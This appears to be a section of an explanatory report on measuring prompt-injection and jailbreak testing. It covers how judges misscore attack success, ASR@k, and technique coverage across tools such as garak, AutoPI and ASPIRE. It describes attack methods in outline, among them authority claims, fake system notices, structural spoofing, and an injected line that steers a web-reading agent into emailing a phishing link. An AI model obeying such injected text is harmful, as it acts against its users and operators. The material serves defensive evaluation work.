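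If a chatbot can take actions, a program can check what it did instead of what it wrote. The shop's chatbot is allowed to apply the discount only to late orders, so a program could compare the order records before and after each attempt. A new discount on an order that arrived on time is strong evidence that the attack worked.

Researchers usually measure the other judges against human labels, but people disagree too. Three annotators labelled each of the 400 replies in JailbreakQR, one of the datasets that Mu used. Their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some disagreements come from an unclear rule rather than from the annotators. For example, the shop would have to decide in advance whether "it's a tree and a number" counts as a leak.

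### The 2024 comparison of four scanners

The first hands-on comparison of these tools found that their judges were a weak point. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu (2024) tested garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval. Giskard, from a company of the same name, can write tests from a description of the application, and Meta's CyberSecEval focuses on insecure code. The researchers ran each tool against four models (Llama 3 8B, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o) with about 5,000 prompts in total. They then labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand and compared these labels with the tools' verdicts.

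In the worst case, garak misjudged 37% of the replies. The researchers also calculated a margin of error for each success rate. The largest they report are 26.4% for garak, 22.7% for PyRIT, 19.8% for CyberSecEval and 15.6% for Giskard. Overall, they found the language-model judges in PyRIT and Giskard more reliable than the fixed rules that garak and CyberSecEval mostly used.

Some of the errors came from small details of wording. One garak rule searched for "ANTI-DAN:" and missed a reply that left out the colon. A Giskard rule counted the word "unethical" as a refusal, although the chatbot had written that it was willing to produce unethical content. Language-model judges made a different kind of error. One was given a reply that refused and then answered in full. It identified the harmful part but still scored the attack as failed, on the grounds that any refusal meant failure.

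The true error rates were probably higher, because the researchers left out every reply with an ambiguous outcome. Their smallest error margins are also hard to believe. One is 0.05% for a category with only 60 labelled garak prompts, where a single mistake would be 1.7%. Developers have since rewritten large parts of these tools, so the figures don't help in choosing one today.

### Newer evidence on judges

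Fujitsu researchers studied garak again in version 0.13.2, in which 82% of the detectors still followed fixed rules. For *When Scanners Lie* (2026), Erez, Hofman and colleagues collected about 23,000 replies from three models and had both garak's detectors and the language model Grok 4.1 judge them. Their results differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of replies in six categories. In one category, which tests whether a model goes along with false claims, they differed on 97%. Reported success rates could vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the judge.

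Disagreement does not show which judge is right, so the researchers used GPT-5.2 as an independent referee. Measured against its verdicts, accuracy rose from 72% to 89% when they replaced the judging in the unstable categories. The referee is also a language model, but the researchers checked it against human labels. Since the judges already agreed well in some categories, a team could save money by using a language-model judge only where the rules do badly.

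The choice of judge model can matter just as much. Davis and colleagues attacked Qwen2-7B with a white-box method called I-GCG and asked three models the same yes-or-no question about the replies. The reported success rate was 6% with Qwen 3.5, 10% with Ministral 3 and 88% with Gemma 4. With the reconstruction method, the three rates were between 36% and 48%. Each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so the three judges scored different replies. The judges had only 8 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones might agree more closely.

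The reconstruction method is this stable partly because it is strict about what counts as a successful attack. On a scale where 0 is perfect, its average error was at most 0.012 for refusals but 0.43 for replies that substantively answered the request. A team that used only this method would miss many successful attacks, and Davis and colleagues advise against using it alone to certify a model as safe.

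Mu tested six judging methods on two sets of replies, running five of them on the same 27-billion-parameter model. The sixth, HarmBench, used its own classifier. On JailbreakQR, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%. JADES's developers had built JailbreakQR, but its lead is more convincing because it also did best on the second set, JailMeter-Eva, which the developers of a rival judge had assembled. Judges that divided the decision into parts generally did better than those that gave a single verdict.

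Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when successes are rare. Of the 330 replies in JailMeter-Eva, 73 are successful jailbreaks, so a judge that always answered "no" would be 78% accurate. JailbreakBench's judge reached 85.5% accuracy, but its precision, the share of flagged replies that were real successes, was only 64.7%. Its scores imply that it flagged 85 replies and was wrong about 30 of them.

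*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit by researchers in Munich and Montreal, compared four automatic judges with human labels and found that their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. One of the four judges was the HarmBench classifier that did well in Mu's test.

The samples probably explain much of the difference. The audit's annotators labelled only replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. They judged 1,437 of these 6,642 replies (22%) to be harmful. The four judges could barely tell harmful replies from harmless ones in a balanced sample of the two. A second automatic judge may therefore be of little use for identifying the first one's false alarms, but this does not mean that judges guess at random on ordinary replies.

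A majority vote would not solve this, because the judges often made the same mistakes. For some forbidden behaviours, almost all the judges gave the same wrong verdict. The shop should therefore not treat two matching verdicts as confirmation unless a person has checked how often both judges are wrong together.

### How errors change the success rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly marks as failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use an equivalent form of this formula:

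observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Suppose 2% of the attempts on the shop's chatbot really obtain the code, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The observed rate is

0.90 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.018 + 0.0294 = 4.7%.

False alarms make up 2.9 of the 4.7 percentage points, or about 62% of the hits. In a run of 12,000 attempts, the judge would flag 216 of the 240 real leaks and raise about 353 false alarms. The false alarms would outnumber the real leaks because 11,760 of the attempts would fail, and the judge wrongly flags 3% of failed attempts.

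False alarms can also hide progress. If a repair halved the shop's true rate to 1%, the observed rate would fall only from 4.7% to 3.9%, and it would still be 3% if the chatbot stopped leaking altogether.

A team that knows its judge's error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the numbers above, this gives 2% again, but the result depends heavily on the specificity. For the same observed rate, a specificity of 98% instead of 97% would give a true rate of 3.1%, and 96% would give 0.9%. To measure a specificity of about 97% to within one point, the team would need to label roughly 1,100 failed attempts by hand.

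Reading all 569 hits might be less work and would remove the false alarms, but it would not recover the 24 missed leaks. These are among more than 11,000 apparent failures, about one in every 476, so a random sample of 100 would probably contain none. A better way to estimate sensitivity is to give the judge known leaks in many forms.

The garak project has begun to publish this kind of information. Its *Detector Quality Metrics* gives detectors an F1 score, which combines precision with sensitivity, and calls anything above 0.8 "excellent". The labels behind these scores come partly from people and partly from language models, and some detectors have no score yet. A good score may not carry over to a real test because precision depends on how common successes are. The shop's hypothetical judge would have an F1 of 0.93 on a benchmark with equal numbers of successes and failures, but only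 0.53, which garak calls "moderate", when 2% of attacks succeed.

### From suspicious behaviour to verified attacks

*Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, January 2026) shows how much a tool's hits can differ from real attacks. The researchers searched for prompt injections in an agent built on GPT-4o-mini that could handle files and email, browse the web and run commands. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm that keeps an archive of situations it has reached and returns to them to try something new. They used simple rules to record a finding whenever the agent's behaviour looked dangerous.

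A finding counted as a verified attack only if the agent read untrusted content containing an injected instruction, performed a dangerous operation immediately afterwards, and completed it. In the shop, the equivalent would be a chatbot that reads a planted product review and then gives a discount on an order that arrived on time.

| Configuration | Findings | Verified attacks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
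| One enhanced agent | 26 | 5 | 19.2% |
| Extra rewards for suspicious and harmful behaviour | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| Three agents with different strategies | 16 | 2 | 12.5% |
| Three simple agents with the same strategy | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |

The configuration with extra rewards had the second-highest number of findings but no verified attacks. The configuration with the fewest findings had the second-highest number of attacks. All five of the enhanced agent's verified attacks were of one type, in which injected text made the target write a file or send an email.

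The exact ranking is not very reliable because each configuration in the table ran with a single random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. When Bhatt and colleagues ran another configuration with five seeds, the number of findings ranged from 0 to 16. The gap between findings and attacks is more reliable, since the researchers estimate that 70% to 90% of findings across their experiments were false alarms. Their strict check could also miss attacks, for instance if the agent did something harmless between reading the instruction and obeying it.

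### One attempt or a hundred

Even with a perfect judge, "attack success rate" (ASR) can mean two things. Per-attempt ASR is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. ASR@*k* is the share of test scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once within *k* attempts. A scenario is one goal in one setting, such as obtaining the discount code through the chat window.

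If each attempt on a scenario succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

ASR@*k* is the average of this value over all scenarios, so it depends on how the weaknesses are distributed. Three imaginary chatbots with the same ASR per attempt illustrate this.

| Distribution of weaknesses | ASR per attempt | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|
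| Every scenario breaks 1% of the time | 1% | 63% |
| One scenario in 10 breaks 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 10% |
| One scenario in 100 always breaks, the rest never | 1% | 1% |

If attempts are independent, an ASR of 1% per attempt is compatible with any ASR@100 from 1% (last row) to 63% (first row), so a team cannot work out one from the other without the results for each scenario. The repairs would differ too. In the last row the shop has one broken rule to fix, while in the first every rule fails occasionally and a customer who kept trying could get past most of them.

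Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose the chatbot never leaks anything and the judge has a specificity of 97%. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, so the tool would report nearly every scenario as broken.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a prompt and tries up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. This correction is rough, because a scenario with many flagged replies is more likely to contain a real success than a scenario with one. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per scenario instead of stopping at the first. The shop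 could also have a person read each flagged reply and continue the attack if it was a false alarm.

### When can two rates be compared?

Before the shop compares its chatbot with another, or one attack with another, five things have to match.

1. Goals. A list of easy or harmless requests produces a high success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, which included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, they considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.
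2. Attempt budget. The same researchers describe a study that reported 89% for one attack and 31% for another against Llama 2 13B. The first attack generated 392 replies per request and used the most promising one, while the second generated a single reply. If every reply had just a 1% chance of success, 392 of them would include at least one success 98% of the time.
3. Judge. Both tests need the same judge, and it needs similar error rates on both targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two chatbots both fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It still reports 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it raises more false alarms on the first and misses more successes on the second.
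4. Sampling settings. Temperature controls how much a model's replies vary. In tests on two Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate within 49 attempts rose with temperature. More requests had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one, and repetition turned that small chance into a success.
5. Threat model. An attacker who can read the target's weights has an advantage over the shop's anonymous customer. A result for a bare model also differs from one for a complete chatbot with a system prompt and filters.

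Repetition alone can be effective. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B unchanged, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. A new attack that needs 50 attempts should therefore beat 50 plain repetitions of the request, not just one.

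Shared test systems remove some of these differences. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same GPT-4o judge. But each attack kept its default settings, so the number of attempts allowed could still vary between attacks. The results are therefore better for comparing models under one attack than for ranking the attacks.

Relative scores also need a fixed reference. For each pair of probe and detector, garak calculates a pass rate (one minus the ASR) and compares it with the results of a group of reference models. If the maintainers replace those models, a chatbot's relative score can change even though its replies have not. The shop should keep the raw replies from every test so that, if it later improves its judge, it can score old and new replies by the same rules. This only partly helps with an adaptive attack, because the old judge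 also influenced which messages the attacker sent.

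## How is coverage measured, and how much do current tools and benchmarks cover?

Even an accurate success rate describes only the attacks that the team sent. If the shop's team sends 12,000 messages in which the writer poses as staff, and none obtains MAPLE20, the team has learned a lot about staff claims but not whether short stories or fake system notices would work. Coverage is how much of what could be tested has been tested. Testers use the word for several quantities, which can differ widely within a single run.

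### What testers count

The table applies five measures to a hypothetical run by the shop's team. The run combines 12 patterns, 5 transformations and 50 goals, and its messages use 9 of the 34 techniques in PIAtlas.

| Measure | What it counts | The shop's result | What can inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Attempts, or different inputs | 12,000 attempts, 3,000 inputs | Repeats and paraphrases |
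| Techniques tried | Techniques that at least one input used | 9 of 34 (26%) | One feeble attempt per technique |
| Technique coverage | Techniques with at least one success | 3 of 34 (9%) | A weak target, or a wrong label |
| Combinations tried | Pairs of a technique and a goal | 450 of 1,700 (26%) | Pairs that make no sense |
| Spread | Average distance between the inputs' embeddings | 0.45, where 0 means identical | Changes of subject, irrelevant text |

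The number of prompts is the easiest coverage measure to report but the least informative, because a team could double it by repeating every message without testing anything new.

Coverage percentages depend on the list of techniques used to calculate them. If PIAtlas added six techniques, the shop's coverage would fall from 9 of 34 to 9 of 40, even though neither the test nor the chatbot had changed. Coverage of 100% would mean only that the team had used every technique already recorded.

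### Techniques tried and techniques that worked

Technique coverage counts only the techniques that succeed, so it depends on both how many the attacker tried and how well the chatbot resisted them. A score of 3 out of 34 could mean that the attacker tried all 34 techniques and the chatbot resisted 31, which would make it fairly robust. It could also mean that the attacker tried only three techniques and all of them worked, in which case the chatbot may have no defences at all.

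The number of techniques that succeed depends partly on the target. AutoPI, the automated attacker that Damianakis and Psounis guide with PIAtlas, succeeded with 31 of 34 techniques against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, but with only 9 against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust model from Anthropic. The lower number doesn't mean that the attacker's search was narrower, because it draws on all 34 techniques whatever the target. The Claude test was also smaller and used a stricter rule for counting a technique.

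A useful report therefore lists the techniques the team tried, including those that failed, and the number of attempts at each. If a technique works in 5% of independent attempts, the team needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The shop could list every technique with its attempts and successes, for example 240 attempts and 12 successes for authority claims, 240 attempts and no successes for fake tool results, and a blank for fiction. Readers could tell from this which techniques failed and which the team never tried.

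The techniques tried are hard to count because a generator does not always follow its instructions. Among 132 successful injections from AutoPI's search, 73% contained the sub-technique the generator was told to use, and 78% contained the broader technique. In a sweep on another benchmark, the generator produced no usable text in 24% of attempts because it declined some of the attackers' goals. Testers should therefore count the techniques that appear in the finished messages, including messages whose attacks failed.

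### Why one missing class matters

An attacker needs only one technique that works, so a target is only as robust as its weakest point. Damianakis and Psounis express this with a short inequality. Let *R_c* be the share of scenarios in which the target survives the best possible attacker who uses only class *c* of techniques. If *C* contains all the classes and the test uses only those in a smaller set *S*, then

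min over *S* of *R_c* ≥ min over *C* of *R_c*.

Adding an attack class to a test can lower the minimum robustness across classes or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A test that omits classes can therefore make a target look more robust than it is, but never less. The measured minimum equals the true minimum only if the test includes the class against which the target is weakest, or one tied with it.

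Suppose the shop's chatbot has these survival rates, and the team tests only the first two classes.

| Class | Survival rate | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 90% | Yes |
| Social engineering | 85% | Yes |
| Structural spoofing | 40% | No |
| Obfuscation | 80% | No |
| Scenario framing | 92% | No |
| Output coercion | 88% | No |

The team would report a survival rate of 85%, but a customer who used structural spoofing, formatting messages to look like notices from the shop's own system, would break the chatbot in 60% of scenarios. The narrow test also wouldn't show a repair. If developers raised survival against structural spoofing from 40% to 90%, the minimum survival rate over all six classes would double to 80%, while the team's figure would stay at 85%.

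Even the minimum over all six classes can be too optimistic, because a real attacker may use different classes in different scenarios. Structural spoofing breaks 60% of the scenarios and obfuscation breaks 20%. If the two sets don't overlap, an attacker who can use both classes breaks 80% of the scenarios, leaving only 20% unbroken, half the minimum in the table.

The inequality assumes the best possible attacker in each class, but real searches fall short of that. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests by Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker used only turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, the model withstood it in 36%. The general search had evidently left much of that technique unexplored. A team interested in one class should give it a separate search budget rather than rely on a general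 search to cover it.

### What common benchmarks leave out

In PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis used their labels to identify the classes in each public benchmark. The table shows the share of templates in each class. A template can belong to several classes, so the rows add up to more than 100%.

| Source | Templates | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion |
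|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 2,000 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100% | 94% | 8% | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 100% | 82% | 9% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| CyberSecEval | 154 | 92% | 13% | 18% | 27% | 26% | 14% |
| All 13 benchmarks | 4,663 | 99% | 35% | 5% | 29% | 14% | 8% |
| LLMail-Inject contest | 4,000 | 99% | 76% | 69% | 67% | 4% | 12% |

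Researchers commonly evaluate defences on the benchmarks in the first four rows, which test tool-using agents. If a class counts as present when at least 5% of a benchmark's templates carry it, each of these benchmarks contains two to four of the six classes. The count of four overstates coverage because it includes obfuscation, which appears in only four templates across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, all of which pass their instructions as data for a tool. None of the four benchmarks' templates uses scenario framing, so a defence that blocked every attack in AgentDojo might offer no protection against role-play.

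Only two sources cover all six classes with real injections, and both are small: CyberSecEval and a set of 20 templates from the 2023 paper that introduced indirect prompt injection. The labelled sources do not include garak or PyRIT, so a team that relies on either would have to label the tools' messages itself.

Contestants in LLMail-Inject, who could change their messages after seeing what failed, used three techniques more often than the benchmarks do. Structural spoofing appears in 76% of their templates, compared with 35% in the benchmarks; obfuscation in 69%, compared with 5%; and social engineering in 67%, compared with 29%.

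Part of this contrast comes from ASB's 2,000 near-copies, which contain no social engineering. Without ASB, the benchmark figure for social engineering rises to about 52%, which closes most of that gap. The other two gaps largely remain, since structural spoofing falls to about 32% and obfuscation rises only to about 9%.

The finding rests on one contest, whose defences gave people a reason to disguise their text, since obfuscation is meant to fool classifiers that screen messages. If the shop has no such filter, its customers have less reason to disguise their messages. The contest shows that people facing these defences used obfuscation far more often than benchmark authors did, but it does not show that obfuscation works best.

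Damianakis and Psounis recommend that every benchmark publish its row of this table. They also suggest that benchmarks include several distinct templates for each class, with extra ones for obfuscation, scenario framing and output coercion, and a section of attacks by people or programs that adapt to a live defence. Publishing the row takes little work and would help even people who prefer another taxonomy.

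### Measuring spread without a taxonomy

Labelling thousands of messages takes work, and the labels commit the team to one taxonomy. Many researchers instead measure variety directly from the text. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes two common approaches. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences a message shares with earlier ones, so a lower score means more varied wording. The other approach compares the messages' embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the text. It usually uses cosine distance, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and increases with the angle between them.

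An average distance can hide how the messages are grouped. The Vendi score estimates how many really different messages a collection contains. A program puts the similarities between all *k* messages into a *k* × *k* grid, divides every entry by *k*, and calculates the grid's eigenvalues λ, which show how much of the collection lies along each independent direction. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

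The score is 1 if all the messages are identical and *k* if they have nothing in common. For three copies of a staff claim and three copies of an unrelated story, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5 and four zeros, and the score is 2. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) applies the score to ordinary generated text and interprets the result as an "effective number" of distinct texts. According to the paper, the value depends on the embedding model, so only scores from the same embedding model are comparable.

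Sometimes the choice of embedding model makes little difference to a ranking. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) used five embedding models to compare methods of generating ideas, and found an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from its main model (1 means the same order). But a ranking of idea generators may be more stable than a ranking of attackers, and the comparison below of AutoPI with its rivals does change with the embedding model.

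A bigger problem is that embeddings also vary with the subject and with irrelevant text. Replacing each goal with a placeholder reduces the effect of the subject. Technique labels largely avoid the effect of irrelevant text, but they have other weaknesses.

A diversity score can also stay high when coverage drops. When Wei and colleagues removed their coverage requirement, just two types of failure remained, but the score fell only from 0.81 to 0.78.

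### AutoPI: searching for many techniques

Damianakis and Psounis published AutoPI in November 2026. They designed it to break a target in many ways, not just often. It attacks agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser, by placing text in something they read.

In one scenario from AgentDojo, a user asks an agent to summarize an article and send the summary to a colleague. The attacker controls some text on the article's web page and wants the agent to send the colleague a phishing link. AutoPI attacks such a scenario in up to three phases:

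1. It tries a fixed injection, called the seed, if the tester has one. AgentDojo supplies a seed that presents the attacker's request as an important message from the user.
2. It sweeps the taxonomy. For each of the 132 sub-techniques, a generator model receives a definition, usually with an example, along with the user's task and the attacker's goal, and writes one short line. AutoPI puts the line on the page and runs the agent.
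3. It refines the lines that failed. A judge model reads what the agent did, picks a reason from a fixed list, such as that the agent treated the line as data, and adds one sentence of explanation. The generator then writes up to three new variants of the same sub-technique.

AutoPI makes at most 1 + 132 + 132 × 3 = 529 attempts per scenario and stops at the first success. In the phishing scenario, the seventh attempt worked, using a line that imitated an error message.

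AutoPI needs no training and no access to the target's weights, but its threat model favors the attacker, who knows what the user has asked for, sees the agent's visible actions after each attempt, and can fail hundreds of times without anyone intervening. Its success rates therefore come from a stress test and don't estimate how often such attacks succeed against deployed agents.

The researchers compared AutoPI with three recent adaptive attackers on AgentDojo. PIMiner first builds a library of strategies by practising on a target. Climbing the Hill (CtH) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against increasingly robust targets. AutoDojo uses a language model to optimize injections for each target, without training beforehand. The target in this table is Qwen3.6-35B.

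| Attacker | Techniques with a success (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed alone | 5 | 5 | 10.4% |
| AutoPI, sweep only | 26 | 54 | 24.4% |
| AutoPI, sweep and refinement | 31 | 78 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, refining only the seed | 20 | 35 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 48 | 57.3% |
| CtH | 21 | 38 | 84.1% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 38 | 62.2% on three of four suites |

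For the last column, the researchers limited PIMiner, CtH and AutoPI to the computing power that AutoPI's full search used, including training. AutoDojo used about three times that limit and skipped the hardest suite of scenarios. On the three suites AutoDojo attempted, AutoPI's full search broke 73.6%. The two coverage columns count successes from longer runs of the rival attackers, which gave them more chances to find new techniques.

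AutoPI's full search covered the most techniques, 31 compared with 22 for PIMiner, the next best. CtH broke about twice as many scenarios, but mostly in the same way. More than 99% of its successes included an authority claim, about as many presented the attacker's goal as a step in the user's task, and 95% argued that the agent had an obligation. CtH is therefore the better attacker for a company that wants to measure how often an agent fails, but its repeated use of the same techniques adds little to a list of what to repair.

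AutoPI itself shows the same trade-off when its full search and a search that only refines the seed each get 529 attempts per scenario. The full search broke 42.9% of scenarios and succeeded with 31 techniques, while refining the seed broke 67.0% but succeeded with only 20. AgentDojo's seed was already close to a working attack, so small changes were often enough to make it succeed, and 99% of these successes kept at least one of the seed's techniques. Refining the seed had produced all 20 techniques by attempt 100, while the full search had found 24 by then and kept finding more.

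Refining a seed works well only if the seed is good. The AgentDojo seed broke none of the 41 scenarios in IPI Arena, a second benchmark for agents. With 529 attempts each, refining that seed broke 12 scenarios and the full search broke 14. The difference is small, but it suggests that a team without a strong seed loses little by running the full search.

AutoPI's full search had no success with 54 of the 132 sub-techniques, and none with emotional appeals, although a rival method did. AutoPI may have stopped too soon, because it tries most disguises near the end of its sweep and never reaches them if an earlier attack succeeds in the same scenario. To map one important scenario fully, a team can let the search continue after a success until it has used all its attempts.

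### Is the comparison circular?

AutoPI generates its attacks from PIAtlas, and its developers also use PIAtlas to measure coverage. AutoPI should therefore score well, so the result needs some independent support. Damianakis and Psounis recognized this problem and made several checks.

First, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful text three times without being told which attacker had written it, and a technique counted if at least two of the three runs found it. The labels therefore do not depend on what the attacker intended, and AutoPI is not credited with a technique merely for requesting it.

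Second, they compared equal numbers of successes, because a larger collection has more chances to include a rare technique. In random samples of 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI's full search covered 22.9 techniques on average, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner, 18.9 for AutoDojo and 16.5 for CtH. This reduces AutoPI's lead over PIMiner from 9 techniques to 2.5. AutoPI's sample contained only about 23 of its 31 techniques, so much of its advantage comes from techniques that succeeded only a few times. These techniques can still be valuable, because one successful French message shows that French can work, but they are also the most sensitive to labelling mistakes.

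Many scenarios in the samples above were easy enough for the seed to break by itself. In the remaining scenarios, with 132 successes per attacker, AutoPI covered 26.0 techniques and PIMiner covered 20.8.

For the third check, the researchers replaced the goals with placeholders and measured the spread of the embeddings by Vendi score, without a taxonomy. With an embedding model instructed to represent rhetorical strategy, AutoPI and PIMiner both scored 9.7. With a second model that received no instruction, PIMiner led with 13.9, while AutoPI's two strategies and CtH scored between 10.6 and 11.8. When the researchers left out the scenarios that the seed could break, AutoPI's full search led with both embedding models.

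These checks make it unlikely that AutoPI's variety is only an artefact of labelling. However, they support a smaller lead than the headline figures of 31 against 22, and that lead depends on the scenarios and the embedding model. They also do not show whether PIAtlas is the right taxonomy. Nobody has yet run AutoPI with a different one, or scored all four attackers against a taxonomy that AutoPI did not use.

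Counting technique labels can also favour attackers that pack several techniques into one message. The labels show which techniques were present, but not whether they helped. In IPI Arena, successful texts from PIMiner averaged 5.2 technique labels each, and those from AutoPI averaged 1.6. In samples of eight successes, PIMiner therefore covered 16.9 techniques and AutoPI 8.8. PIMiner also covered more techniques in samples of eight from AgentDojo, where AutoPI covered more only from about 60 successes.

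The results for Claude Haiku 5.5 are much weaker evidence. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than those of the other attackers, and its class coverage 25% to 400% higher, but the success rates are based on only a few successes. AutoPI's full search broke 6 of 97 scenarios, while CtH and PIMiner each broke 5, so one more or one fewer success could erase the difference. On the 57 scenarios that AutoDojo could run, AutoPI broke 6 and AutoDojo 4. The seed alone broke 4, so the full search added two.

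The class counts are based on the same few successes. AutoPI's six successes covered five classes, compared with four for CtH, two for PIMiner and one for AutoDojo. AutoPI's 400% advantage over AutoDojo is therefore a difference of four classes. The test shows that all four attackers had great difficulty with this model, but the successes are too few to rank them.

### ASPIRE: counting different vulnerabilities

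*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage in a different unit, the distinct vulnerability. The system, from researchers at Google and Michigan State University, looks for ways to manipulate an agent without starting from a fixed list of goals. It defines a vulnerability as a combination of a harmful consequence, an injection method and the environment where the agent reads the injected text. Each combination counts once, however many tests succeed with it.

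If the shop's chatbot can read reviews and apply discounts, one combination would be a disguised instruction in a product review that causes an unauthorized discount. A planted delivery note that causes the same discount would be a separate combination, because developers might have to protect a different source.

ASPIRE first examines the agent's tools and builds a graph of possible routes from outside text to harmful actions. Two model-based components then propose tests. The Explore expert looks for consequences and routes that have not yet succeeded, and the Exploit expert fixes attacks that nearly worked and varies those that did. Another component writes the injected text and an innocent user request that will lead the agent to read it. After each test, ASPIRE records on the graph how far the injection got. For instance, if the agent read the text but ignored it, the next test can keep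 the same route and change the user's request.

The researchers ran the system with each expert alone and with both together:

| Search | Successful tests | Different vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The Exploit expert had a higher success rate than the Explore expert but found less than a third as many vulnerabilities. Choosing between them by success rate would have meant picking the one that missed most of the problems. The gap is partly due to the experiment's design, because the Exploit expert, when run alone, could work only with candidates from the initial examination of the agent and had little opportunity to find anything else. The comparison is good evidence that success rate and the number of vulnerabilities found can rank methods differently, but weaker evidence that exploitation necessarily finds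 so few.

The same disagreement appears when He and colleagues add defences. PI-Guard detects injected instructions, while MELON reruns the agent with the user's request hidden to expose suspicious actions. PI-Guard lowered the success rate more on both benchmarks, but MELON removed more of the 96 vulnerabilities (18, compared with 12 for PI-Guard). All six injection methods still worked at least once under each defence. Because the search adapts and may take a different path each time, a difference of six vulnerabilities is too small to rank the two defences.

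Even a count of different vulnerabilities can hide a lopsided result. He and colleagues therefore calculate evenness, also called normalized entropy. If *p_k* is the share of vulnerabilities in category *k*, and there are *K* categories,

*H* = −Σ *p_k* ln *p_k* / ln *K*.

The result is 1 if every category has an equal share and 0 if one category has everything. If the shop found 100 vulnerabilities of four types, 25 of each would give 1, while 97 of one type and one of each of the others would give 0.12. In ASPIRE, the evenness of consequences fell from 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker model to 0.59 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, while the evenness of methods stayed between 0.77 and 0.79. The smaller model used its methods about as evenly as the larger one but concentrated on fewer kinds of harm.

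ASPIRE also tracks coverage of the target. Its successful attacks entered through 60 of the 61 tools that agents used to read information, but triggered only 52 of the 90 tools that could change something. In AgentDyn, the more complicated benchmark, they triggered 27 of 63 such tools. Many actions there require several earlier steps, so an attack can enter easily and still fail to reach them. Reporting only the coverage of reading tools would make the test look nearly complete.

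The count of 96 is hard to compare with results from other tools because ASPIRE generates some of its own consequences, and the total depends on how finely it divides them. One system might count "sends an unauthorized email" once, while another counts a separate consequence for each kind of email. PIAtlas avoids part of this problem by publishing its list, but it omits consequences and environments, which ASPIRE records. ASPIRE's 52.4% and AutoPI's 42.9% are not comparable either. ASPIRE's figure is the share of individual tests that succeeded, using goals and user requests it chose itself, while AutoPI's is the share of fixed scenarios broken at least once.

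### Do these results apply to plain chatbots?

Both systems attack agents that read outside text and take actions. The coverage measures also apply, almost unchanged, to plain chatbots, which only read messages and reply, like the shop's chatbot without access to reviews or orders. PIAtlas covers direct and indirect injections into both chatbots and agents, and the weakest-class inequality holds for any target and any list of classes. For a plain chatbot, the chat window is the only environment, so ASPIRE's three-part unit reduces to a goal and a method, which gives a grid much like the one Rainbow Teaming fills.

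The numbers apply less well to the shop's chat window. A customer's message carries more authority than a web page or an email, so a plain request may work better in chat, while a fake system notice may work better or worse than it does in a document. AutoPI also gives its generator the innocent user's task, so that the injected line can pass for part of it. In the shop's chat window, the customer is the attacker, so there is no innocent task to imitate.

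The goals differ too. Most of AgentDojo's goals are actions, such as sending a link or a payment, and a program can check whether they happened. The shop wants to stop its chatbot from revealing a secret. An agent that refuses suspicious payments may still reveal a code, and a chatbot that protects the code may be tricked into applying discounts if it gains the power to do so. The AutoPI and ASPIRE experiments don't test whether the same techniques would work for both goals.

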